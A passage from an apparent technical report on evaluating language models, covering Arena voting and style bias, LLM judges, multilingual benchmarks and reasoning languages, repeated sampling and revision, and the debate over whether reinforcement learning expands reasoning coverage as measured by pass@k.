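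Voters may also reward appearance. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who helped to run the Arena, addressed this in *Does Style Matter?* (2024) by adding style to the statistical model behind the ratings:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + s × d))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference in style between their answers, and s is the effect of style, which the procedure estimates from all the votes. The actual procedure uses separate style terms for length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment can go too far, however, since answers are sometimes longer because they are more thorough.

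A more serious criticism came in April 2025, when Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let some developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, which could help a developer train a model to please the Arena's voters.

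Such a best result is partly luck. With 27 equally good versions and a standard error of 10 points for each rating, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high, which is two-thirds of o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o. A rating based only on votes cast after release would avoid this error.

The Arena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors. They argued that all developers were welcome to submit models for testing, and that the others were not treated unfairly if one chose to submit more. This reply addresses the charge of favouritism better than it addresses the statistical problem, which arises whenever a developer can hide its weaker results.

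Scale AI started a rival voting system, SEAL Showdown, in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that the system's unpaid voters came from more than 100 countries. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* analysis, voters consistently ranked GPT-5 significantly below other models, despite its near-perfect score on AIME 2025.

### Language models as judges

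Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many benchmarks use a language model as the evaluator. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured how often such evaluators agree with people. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

The same study found several biases. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and an early Claude model only 24%. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts match. The researchers also padded answers by repeating their points in different words. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 9% of cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude did so in 91%. GPT-4 and Claude also seemed to favour their own answers, but the data were too limited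 to prove it.

These models are old, and the exact rates don't apply to current judges. The study's findings on mathematics are more likely to remain relevant, because they concern how the judge works. GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 answers to mathematics problems, often because a wrong answer it was shown misled it. When it first solved each problem separately and used its own solution as a reference, it misjudged only 3. The judge in ToolComp had an even easier task, because it compared each final answer with a key that people had already checked.

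## Spanish conversations, translated exams and reasoning in other languages

A model that is "good at Spanish" may write answers that Spanish speakers like, answer exam questions correctly in Spanish, or solve hard problems set in Spanish. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. o1's lead over GPT-4o was modest in Spanish conversation and much clearer on a translated exam. The most detailed experiments on reasoning in other languages use open models, because researchers can read and control their chains of thought, whereas OpenAI hides o1's.

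### What Spanish speakers preferred

Scale AI's *Spanish* leaderboard uses 1,000 single-turn prompts, which the model answers once with no follow-up. Scale selected them over several reviews from more than 2,500 that fluent speakers had drafted. They fall into 13 categories, including schoolwork, programming help and daily tasks such as travel and cooking, and cover users in Spain, Mexico and the rest of Latin America. As on the coding leaderboard, three raters compare each pair of answers. They also check for faults that an English test would miss, such as sentence constructions carried over from English.

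These are some of the 22 ratings. The last column applies the same interval-based ranking rule as Scale's other leaderboards:

| Model | Rating | Rank by Scale's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (December 2024) | 1,176 ± 38 | 1 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 1,134 ± 36 | 1 |
| Gemini Pro Flash 2 | 1,119 ± 32 | 1 |
| o1-preview | 1,111 ± 27 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 1,108 ± 34 | 1 |
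| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1,084 ± 24 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 1,079 ± 33 | 2 |

Scale's page gives the models separate numbers from 1 to 22, but by Scale's rule the first five tie. o1-preview is barely included in the tie, because its interval ends at 1,138, exactly where Gemini 2.0 Pro's begins.

o1 is 50 points above the May GPT-4o, which corresponds to winning about 57% of direct comparisons. Their intervals overlap slightly, but the gap is 2.3 standard errors if the errors are independent, so raters probably did prefer o1. The 95% confidence interval for its win share runs from about 51% to 63%. o1-preview had led the leaderboard in autumn 2024 with 1,119 points. Its final lead over GPT-4o is 27 points, a win share of 54%, and could be chance.

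Reasoning training was neither necessary nor sufficient for a high rating. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a non-reasoning model, has the highest rating, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, is level with GPT-4o. Some of o1's lead may come from skills other than Spanish, since better code or a better explanation of a physics problem would also win votes. Scale publishes only an overall rating, so outsiders can't check this by category.

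Spanish is also a poor stand-in for other languages, because developers have more text to train on in Spanish than in most of them. On OpenAI's translated exam, GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 all scored highest in English and second highest in Spanish. A Spanish leaderboard therefore shows these models close to their best outside English.

### One exam in 15 languages

For the o1 system card, OpenAI had professional translators put the MMLU exam into 14 languages. It had relied on machine translation when it tested GPT-4. The table shows eight of the 15 versions, and its last column gives the share of GPT-4o's errors that disappeared with o1:

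| Language | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Fall in errors, GPT-4o to o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.7% | 90.8% | 92.3% | 32% |
| Spanish | 84.9% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 33% |
| German | 82.9% | 85.7% | 89.0% | 36% |
| Arabic | 81.6% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 40% |
| Hindi | 80.6% | 87.8% | 88.3% | 40% |
| Bengali | 80.1% | 86.2% | 87.3% | 36% |
| Swahili | 77.1% | 84.8% | 85.4% | 36% |
| Yoruba | 62.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% | 35% |

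The gap between languages, in points, narrowed a lot from GPT-4o to o1. GPT-4o scored 26.8 points lower in Yoruba than in English, and o1 scored 16.9 points lower. But errors fell by between 31% and 40% in all 15 languages, and the same percentage fall in every language would narrow the gap by itself. If every language lost a third of its errors, the 26.8-point gap would shrink to about 18 points, close to the 16.9 that OpenAI measured.

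o1 cut errors by about the same proportion in every language, so the weaker languages, where GPT-4o had made more errors, gained more points. GPT-4o made 3.4 times as many errors in Yoruba as in English, and o1 made 3.2 times as many. A Yoruba speaker would still get a wrong answer from o1 to about one question in four, compared with one in 13 for an English speaker. With 14,042 questions per language, sampling error is well under a percentage point, too small to explain o1's gains.

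OpenAI's tables probably contain another error, in the English scores. The launch post swaps the MMLU scores that the system card gives for o1 and o1-preview. The system card, which puts o1 ahead, is more plausible because o1 also beats o1-preview in all 14 translations.

### Gaps that come from the test

Errors in translation or marking can also cause a low score in another language. Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google found both problems in MGSM, the multilingual arithmetic test (*Mind the Gap... or Not?*, 2025). GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but 80.0% in French, which is strange because there is so much French training text.

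More than half of that gap came from the way French speakers write numbers. They may write two thousand as "2.000", which the marking program read as 2. A program that recognised French number formats raised GPT-5's score by 10 points. In Bengali, some models answered in Bengali numerals, which the program also misread. Mostly for this reason, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored only 45.2% in Bengali, and its score rose to 91.2% after the repairs.

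The other errors were in the questions, even though humans had translated them. For example, three German questions had changed meaning, so a model that understood them perfectly would get them wrong. In one English problem "every second" glass is cheaper, but in the German version every additional glass is cheaper. In another, an orange costs "5 less" than a watermelon in English but five times less in German. The third is about how many girls are not in the scouts, and the German version left out the "not".

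After the team corrected the questions, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French, which narrowed the gap from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three of the 250 problems. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because the team re-translated questions that most strong models had failed and reworded some that they still failed. These changes could have removed problems that were fair but hard, though the fix to the number formats doesn't have this weakness.

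The corrected test is now too easy to reveal much about strong models. DeepSeek-R1 averages 97.4% in the ten languages other than English, and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 averages 97.7%. Weaker models still do noticeably worse in some languages. GPT OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored 99.6% in English but 81.2% in Swahili.

### Longer reasoning in stronger and weaker languages

*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tests whether reasoning that a model learns in English also helps it in other languages. The study uses s1, a family of models built by training Alibaba's multilingual Qwen2.5 on only 1,000 English chains of thought. Raising the reasoning limit from 500 to 8,000 tokens improved the 14-billion-parameter version's score on the original MGSM by 9.4 points, averaged over ten languages other than English. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters,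 gained only 1.8 points.

The gains differed between languages. These are scores for the 14-billion-parameter s1 and the Qwen model it came from:

| Language of the question | Qwen2.5 | s1 | Gain in points | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0% | 92.4% | 10.4 | 58% |
| French | 67.6% | 83.2% | 15.6 | 48% |
| Chinese | 84.0% | 87.6% | 3.6 | 23% |
| Swahili | 40.4% | 57.2% | 16.8 | 28% |
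| Telugu | 50.8% | 58.0% | 7.2 | 15% |

The study highlights Swahili's relative gain of 41.6%, the largest of any language, but the gain was so large partly because Swahili's starting score was low. Measured by the reduction in errors, English benefited about twice as much as Swahili and four times as much as Telugu. o1's improvement on MMLU was far more even across languages, but the two tests measure different things, and faulty questions may have lowered some of the MGSM scores.

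The benefit of longer reasoning was also mostly limited to mathematics and science. On a multilingual version of MMLU, raising the reasoning limit from 500 to 8,000 tokens increased scores by 11.5 points in scientific and technical subjects and 3.2 in business, but lowered them by 2 in medicine. Longer reasoning also substantially lowered scores on a set of English questions about food customs around the world.

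### Misunderstanding the question

A model could fail a Swahili problem because it misreads the question or because it reasons badly afterwards. The s1 team varied the two separately. It could steer the language of the chain of thought with an instruction and an opening phrase in that language, so it tested every combination of 11 question languages and 11 reasoning languages. Four of these combinations show the effect:

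| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 94.4% | 84.0% |
| Question in Swahili | 59.6% | 44.4% |

When the question and the reasoning are both in Swahili, switching only the reasoning to English adds 15 points, while switching only the question adds 40. Reading Swahili therefore lowered this model's score more than reasoning in it did.

By default, s1 reasons almost entirely in English, whatever the language of the question. It often quotes a phrase from the question and works out in English what it means. In a Japanese problem about making a robe, for example, it quoted the words for the white fibre and considered whether "half" referred to the amount of blue fibre. If the model misreads the phrase, its answer will be wrong even if the rest of its reasoning is flawless.

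*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by supplying an English translation of the question at the start of the chain of thought. On the easier questions of PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, Qwen3-4B's score in Swahili rose from 29.3% to 88.0%. On the hardest questions tested, it rose from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to the model's 53.9% in English. Across five models and ten languages, the quality of a model's translations into English had a correlation of 0.95 with its relative reasoning score.

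Supplying the English text would also fix any question that the benchmark's translators had got wrong, so the experiment may slightly overstate how often the model was at fault. But bad translations can't explain a jump of almost 59 points. Misreading by the model explains less of the gap with English in languages it already reads well. In German, supplying the English text raised the score only from 88.0% to 89.6%, still well below the 96.5% for English.

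Kang's team then trained a detector to flag questions the model had probably misunderstood. Translating only the flagged questions, about 20% of the total, raised the average score from 81.1% to 88.0%. Translating every question raised it to 89.4%.

### Making a model reason in the user's language

English reasoning may give better answers, but a user who doesn't read English can't check the reasoning. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured what is lost when a model reasons in another language. They gave AIME problems in 11 languages to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's chains of thought. When they simply told the model which language to reason in, it used that language 46% of the time. When they asked for French, it nearly always reasoned in English.

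The team then started the chain of thought with a sentence in the desired language. This raised compliance to 98% but cut accuracy from 26% to 17%. The same change did not lower the model's accuracy on the much easier MGSM problems. Making the 32-billion-parameter version of s1 reason in the language of the question lowered its score by less than a point in well-resourced languages but by more than 7 points in the other four. Reasoning in Swahili also took about 3.5 times as much computation as reasoning in French, probably because the same sentence takes more tokens in Swahili.

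These experiments took models that had learned to reason mainly in English and made them reason in another language. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) instead gave English and non-English reasoning the same amount of training. For each of five languages, they trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on roughly 500,000 translated examples. For French, for example, both copies saw French questions and answers, but one learned from French chains of thought and the other from English ones.

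Reasoning in the user's language now lowered scores by only 1.9 to 3.5 points on average over five benchmarks. Most of the earlier penalty therefore seems to come from a lack of training, not from an inherent disadvantage of other languages. On the hard problems of AIME, the penalty was still 5 to 7 points in French, German, Spanish and Chinese, and 12 in Swahili. On school arithmetic in Swahili, however, the copy that reasoned in Swahili did better, by 93.2% to 89.7%.

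Lasbordes and colleagues also compared how training had changed the models' layers, the successive stages in which a language model processes text. The changes in the middle layers were similar across languages, while those in the first and last layers differed. When the team replaced some of the French model's middle layers with those of a model trained to reason in English, the French model kept reasoning in French and recovered 89% of the lost accuracy. The same swap recovered only 27% for Chinese. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) also found signs of a shared process, as the models' internal states moved towards an English-centred pattern in every language, most clearly in well-resourced ones.

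Models trained on translated chains of thought sometimes do worse than models trained on English ones, even when the content is identical. For *Isolating the Language Shell*, Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026) took about 7,200 correct English solutions and made two other versions of each, one fully translated and one in English with key terms in the target language. They trained two small models separately on each version in Korean, Chinese and German. On medium-difficulty Korean problems, the Qwen model scored 40.8% after training on the mixed version, 35.2% after the English version and 25.6% after the full translation.

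The other model, Gemma, showed no clear differences. Of 36 comparisons between versions, five were significant without correction for multiple comparisons, and chance alone would produce about two. But all five involved Qwen and favoured English or mixed text over full translation, which makes a real effect for that model more likely.

Two further studies suggest that English still has an advantage. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models usually answered more accurately when given English translations of Swahili or Telugu chains of thought than when given the originals. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports that even the best large models don't reason entirely in the requested language.

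### Questions written in French, Spanish and Chinese

An exam translated from English can't test whether a model understands a pun or knows about a local holiday that wasn't in the original. For *MultiNRC*, Fabbri, Mares and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) had native speakers write 1,055 questions in French, Spanish and Chinese. One Spanish question asks for flight dates to Cancún that include the Día de la Candelaria and two full weekends. The model has to know that the holiday is on 2 February and then use a calendar to find the dates. Other questions involve riddles, grammar, or calculations with local units and customs.

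These are some of the scores, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3-pro, high effort | 49.0 ± 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 with thinking | 33.9 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 without thinking | 29.0 ± 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (first version) | 24.3 ± 2.6 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 22.2 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.2 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.4 ± 2.0 |

The clearest comparison is between the two Claude scores. Thinking added 4.9 points, or 2.4 standard errors, so longer reasoning probably helped here, outside mathematics and translated exams. o3-pro's lead over GPT-4o is far larger, but o3-pro is a newer and generally stronger model. The team didn't test o1.

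The low scores partly reflect how the team chose the questions. It kept a question only if at least three of five models failed it, so the five averaged at most 40% on those attempts. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were among the five, but GPT-4.1 wasn't, so the near-tie between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 probably understates o4-mini's ability.

Native speakers also wrote English equivalents of the cultural and mathematical questions. On the mathematical questions, models scored higher on the English versions by an average of 19.1 points for Spanish, 12.5 for Chinese and 1.0 for French. On the cultural questions, average scores on the English versions were slightly higher for Spanish and Chinese but 5 points lower for French. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the models recall the facts needed for the calculations more reliably in English.

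The selection may exaggerate that effect, because the team chose questions that models had failed in the original language, not in English. Translators who try to preserve a question's logic may also make it clearer. But neither explains the near-zero difference in French, where the team used the same procedure.

### Following instructions over several turns

SEAL Spanish ends after one answer, but a real user may add requests and expect the model to remember the earlier ones. Meta's researchers He, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-IF*, tested this with 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. The first message might ask for an advertisement without commas, and the second might ask for capital letters throughout. Both rules then still apply at the third turn. A program checks each rule, and the score averages four versions of accuracy, some stricter than others:

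| Language | GPT-4o, turn 1 | o1-preview, turn 1 | GPT-4o, turn 3 | o1-preview, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.4% | 85.6% | 70.1% | 77.3% |
| Spanish | 87.6% | 91.2% | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| Hindi | 81.2% | 87.1% | 62.1% | 70.9% |
| Russian | 78.9% | 83.5% | 50.1% | 53.1% |
| Average of all eight | 84.3% | 87.7% | 63.1% | 70.7% |

o1-preview's average lead grew from 3.4 points at the first turn to 7.6 at the third, when it was ahead in every language. One reason may be that it recovered from mistakes more often. The two o1 models later obeyed about 25% of the instructions they had previously missed, the highest share of the 14 models. He and colleagues credit the hidden chain of thought, although they had no version of o1 without one to compare.

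Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a non-reasoning model, also averaged 70.7% at the third turn without a long chain of thought. It may have had an advantage, because the team used the same Llama model to write the later messages and translate the conversations. Human reviewers rewrote about 15% of the translations.

At the first turn, GPT-4o beat o1-preview in English but lost in all seven other languages. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with the full o1, which scored 86.7% in English, behind GPT-4o's 88.6%, but led by 3 to 5 points in Spanish, French and Japanese. Both teams built on the same English test, which had been public since 2023. Developers may have tuned some models to it, but neither team checked for this.

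The Spanish part of M-IFEval has only 115 prompts, which contain 137 instructions. o1 followed 127 of them and GPT-4o followed 123. The two models did equally well on the general instructions, so o1's lead comes entirely from the 24 instructions specific to Spanish, of which it followed 18 and GPT-4o followed 14. None of the eight models tested, including o1, could use the letter ñ exactly as many times as the prompt required.

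## Giving models many attempts

A model without reasoning training can still use more test-time compute by answering the same question many times. If GPT-4o matched o1 when given 100 attempts, o1's lead would come more from computation than from new ability. Extra attempts closed the gap on some tasks, but a wide gap remained on others. Most of the gains from extra attempts depended on a reliable way to pick the right answer.

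### Voting, selecting and revising

Extra attempts can run in parallel or in sequence. In parallel, the model answers the question several times from scratch. A majority vote can then pick the final answer using only the answers themselves, or a verifier can select it. The verifier may be a test program, a trained scoring model or a language model acting as a judge. In sequence, which is called revision, the model criticises its earlier answer and writes a new one.

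For parallel attempts, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, split the result into two factors:

final success = chance that a correct candidate exists × chance that the method then chooses it

The first factor is called coverage. Averaged over a benchmark, it is the same as pass@k.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance that 64 independent attempts all fail is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%, so coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is right) is 99.9%. Suppose also that one wrong answer comes up 20% of the time and the other wrong answers are all rare. On average, the right answer gets 6.4 votes and the popular wrong one gets 12.8. The right answer wins the vote only about 7% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt, and with 256 attempts it would win less than 1% of the time.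 With a perfect verifier choosing the answer instead, the same 64 attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time.

The calculation only works if the model has a 10% chance of solving that particular problem on each attempt. A model that always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest gains nothing from more attempts.

Yang and colleagues have a similar formula for revision. If p is the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and d the share of right answers that it spoils, then

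gain = (1 − p) × r − p × d

If r is 20% and d is 5%, a model that starts at 60% gains 5 points, and one that starts at 90% loses 2.5. The break-even starting score is r / (r + d), which is 80% here.

A reasoning model can make many attempts inside a single chain of thought by trying an approach, checking it and trying another. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps only when checking is easier than solving. If each try fails with probability f and the model always recognises a success, k independent tries all fail with probability f^k, but further tries help little if the model can't recognise a success.

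The team tested the idea on a small Llama model with two tasks. In the Countdown game, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the model was better at checking an equation than at finding one. Results from reinforcement learning on this game improved steadily as the team raised the token limit from 512 to 2,048. On long multiplication, which the model was poor at checking, the improvement levelled off. When the team first trained the model on solutions that included checks, longer reasoning helped with multiplication too.

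### GPT-4o and o1 under repeated calls

The Microsoft study *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* compared four non-reasoning and five reasoning models on eight kinds of task. These included familiar benchmarks such as AIME and GPQA, as well as calendar planning, mazes, questions about positions on a map, and two classic search problems. The search problems were 3SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, and the travelling salesman problem (TSP), which involves finding the shortest route through a set of points.

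GPT-4o and o1 attempted each question five times. The best-of-5 score is a pass@5 score, so it assumes a perfect verifier:

| Task | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o, best of 5 | o1, average | o1, best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 48.1% | 74.2% | 76.7% | 90.4% |
| Map questions | 66.4% | 78.2% | 83.8% | 89.1% |
| Mazes | 45.1% | 68.3% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| 3SAT | 13.0% | 35.1% | 88.9% | 98.4% |

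On GPQA, GPT-4o's best of 5 came within 2.5 points of o1's average. The Microsoft team takes such narrow gaps as a sign that a model trained to pick the best of GPT-4o's answers could come close to the best reasoning models. But GPQA questions have four options, so five blind guesses would include the right one 1 − 0.75^5 = 76% of the time, more often than GPT-4o's five answers did. The best-of-5 score on GPQA is therefore almost no evidence of what GPT-4o could do. The map and maze questions are multiple choice too. On 3SAT, which has no options to choose from, GPT-4o's best of 5 was 54 points below o1's average.

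GPT-4o got up to 256 attempts at each AIME 2025 and TSP question. On 100 easy TSP problems, its best-of-n score rose from 42% to 95%, nearly level with o1. On AIME 2025, the score rose by about the same amount each time the number of attempts doubled. On 100 hard TSP problems, even 256 attempts made little difference.

The easy TSP result is the best case for repeated attempts, and a user could largely reproduce it by measuring the routes and keeping the shortest. On AIME, a user without the answer key couldn't check answers this way, so they would have to rely on voting or a fallible judge and would score below best-of-n.

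The team also tried revision, with up to 32 rounds for GPT-4o. After each wrong answer, the same model acted as a critic that could see the correct answer and gave feedback without revealing it. This gives a model far more help than asking it to check its own work without the answer. For GPT-4o, revision worked better than fresh attempts on easy TSP problems but worse on AIME, perhaps because GPT-4o is poor at finding flaws in mathematical solutions. o1 gained more from feedback than from fresh attempts.

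Models that used more tokens were not reliably more accurate. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within 3 points of each other, but DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens. o1's chains of thought tended to be short on the questions it always got right. Harder problems both take more tokens and cause more errors, so this doesn't mean that long reasoning made its answers worse. On TSP, token use stopped growing at about the sixth of eight difficulty levels, while accuracy kept falling.

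### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI has not released the model it trained into o1, so outsiders can't compare the two. They can make this comparison with open models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental relative of DeepSeek-R1. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples.

Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and compares them:

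advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

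*DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's January 2025 preprint, reports that R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. With majority voting, the score reached 86.7%, about one problem above o1's score with voting. For the version of the work published in *Nature* that September, Nature Asia gives 77.9% on what appears to be the same exam, about two problems above the preprint's 71.0%.

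The 55-point gain shows how much reinforcement learning can add to a known starting model. It doesn't separate the effect of training from that of test-time compute, because chains of thought can grow much longer during this kind of training. It also doesn't show whether R1-Zero learned to solve new problems or became more consistent on problems its starting model could already solve sometimes.

### The case that training adds no new ability

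Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to settle this by giving both the starting model and the trained model a large number of attempts. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad questions:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
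| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the single-attempt score, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by 5 points. The team saw the starting model catch up and overtake on other mathematics tests, and on programming and visual problems. Their argument runs as follows:

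1. If a model solves a problem at least once in a realistic number of attempts, the problem is within its ability.
2. By this measure, the starting model can solve more problems than the trained one.
3. Nearly all the problems that the trained model solves are ones that the starting model also solves.
4. Training therefore makes correct answers more frequent but doesn't add new reasoning ability.

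Lucky guesses are the most obvious reason to doubt the first premise. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per AIME problem. With that many attempts, guessing uniformly at random among the 1,000 possible answers would find the correct one at least once on 64% of the problems.

The team therefore removed the AIME 2024 problems that the starting model could guess without working through them, which left 18, and read the successful chains of thought on the hardest of these. The starting model had a valid solution to five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six. On hard questions from a school arithmetic test, the starting model had valid solutions to 24 of 25 and the trained model to 23 of 25. Luck doesn't seem to explain the result, although the AIME sample is tiny. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass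 a full set of tests by accident.

The CoT-pass@k metric guards against lucky guesses by requiring a valid chain of thought as well as a right answer. Tu and colleagues report that it often shows larger gains from reinforcement learning than pass@k does.

The team's own tables don't always support the second premise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms and tested each version on two sets of problems outside the training data. At 256 attempts, the trained model was slightly ahead of the original in nine of the 12 comparisons, including all six on MATH-500. The clear loss on Omni-MATH appeared only with longer training.

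For the third premise, the team listed which AIME 2024 problems each model solved. The starting model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved 19 of those. The starting model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but the team checked this on only two AIME problems.

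Even if all three premises were true, the starting model's extra coverage would be useful in practice only if the correct answers could be picked out. A user who asks once gets a right answer 10% of the time from the starting model and 25% to 28% of the time from the trained one. To benefit from the starting model's 69%, the user needs 256 attempts and a verifier that recognises the rare correct one. Yue and colleagues accept this, and use pass@k to measure the limits of a model's ability rather than its usefulness.

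The researchers found a different pattern with distillation, in which a model learns from solutions that a stronger model wrote. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its starting model at every number of attempts. Unlike reinforcement learning, which has to work with what the model itself produces, distillation brings in solutions from outside.

### Longer training and the retests of 2026

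One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested had not trained for long enough. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL, a much longer training scheme. Its developers reported that the trained model found solutions the starting model did not reach through repeated sampling. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. When Tu's team re-scored the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, it got 45.6% on AIME 2024, against a reported 48.1%, and 33.9% on AIME 2025, against 33.3%. These single-attempt scores are close to the reported ones, but they can't show whether the model learned to solve problems that the starting model could not.

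*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026), a single-author study unconnected with SELF-POT, tested that directly. Scores at neighbouring values of k come from the same attempts, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves really cross. To count a crossover, Yang required a trained model to be reliably ahead at some number of attempts and reliably behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested at the usual token limits, only one met this standard, and it no longer did so after correction for multiple comparisons. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence.

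The token limit alone could change whether a starting model, given many attempts, overtook its trained version. With 8,000 tokens per answer, one starting model hit the limit on 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR-1.5B, the model trained from it. At that limit, the starting model never overtook DeepScaleR-1.5B. At 16,000 tokens it did so by a margin that could be due to chance, and at 32,000 it clearly overtook it on the same 1,000 problems.

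Yang then ran four trained models on 1,060 fresh competition problems, with 128 attempts each and a limit of 32,000 tokens:

| Trained model | Lead over starting model, 1 attempt | Lead, 128 attempts | Reliable crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

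ProRL's model thus fell behind on competition mathematics, the kind of problem at the centre of the dispute, but not on two sets of programming problems, where Yang used an 8,000-token limit. The two 1.5B models share one starting model, and the two 7B models share another. Both starting models had already learned long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, so the table shows the effect of training reasoning models further, not of turning a chat model into a reasoning model.

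The totals combine gains on some problems with losses on others. With 128 attempts at each problem, ProRL's model solved 11 problems that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 33 that the starting model had. On each of two AIME problems, the starting model was right in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model got one of them right 105 times and never solved the other.

On the lost problems, the trained models often gave the same wrong answer in more than half of their responses. Some losses might be due to chance, but Yang also sampled 4,352 attempts on each of 22 problems lost in an earlier test of ProRL's model, and 13 still had no correct answer.

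Yang also trained a small Qwen model in five ways and tested each version on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. The four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts, though only one of these crossovers met Yang's standard. At 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the starting model, while the fifth version, which learned from reference solutions, solved 24 more. These differences are all under one percentage point. With a single attempt, one GRPO version had gained 23 percentage points over the starting model and the fifth version had gained 12.

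Other papers help explain the losses. GRPO gets no training signal from the rewards when every answer in a group fails, and with a 1% success rate, eight attempts at a problem all fail 92% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that losses were concentrated on these rarely solved problems, and that keeping the model close to its starting point on them preserved the rare solutions. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a more general result for a simplified model in which training shifts probability between strategies shared by many problems. If each strategy suits only certain problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem, though real training may not fit that model exactly.

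Better training can raise coverage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these before starting reinforcement learning, and repeated the process for three rounds. Average pass@256 across five models rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher supplied new solutions, the gain is as consistent with Yue's finding on distillation as it is with a benefit from reinforcement learning.

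Setlur and colleagues used no teacher during reinforcement learning and reported that their trained model had higher coverage than the starting model on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. They measured coverage at only 32 attempts, so the starting model could still overtake the trained one with more attempts. One of the reliable crossovers in Yang's study came at around 200 attempts.

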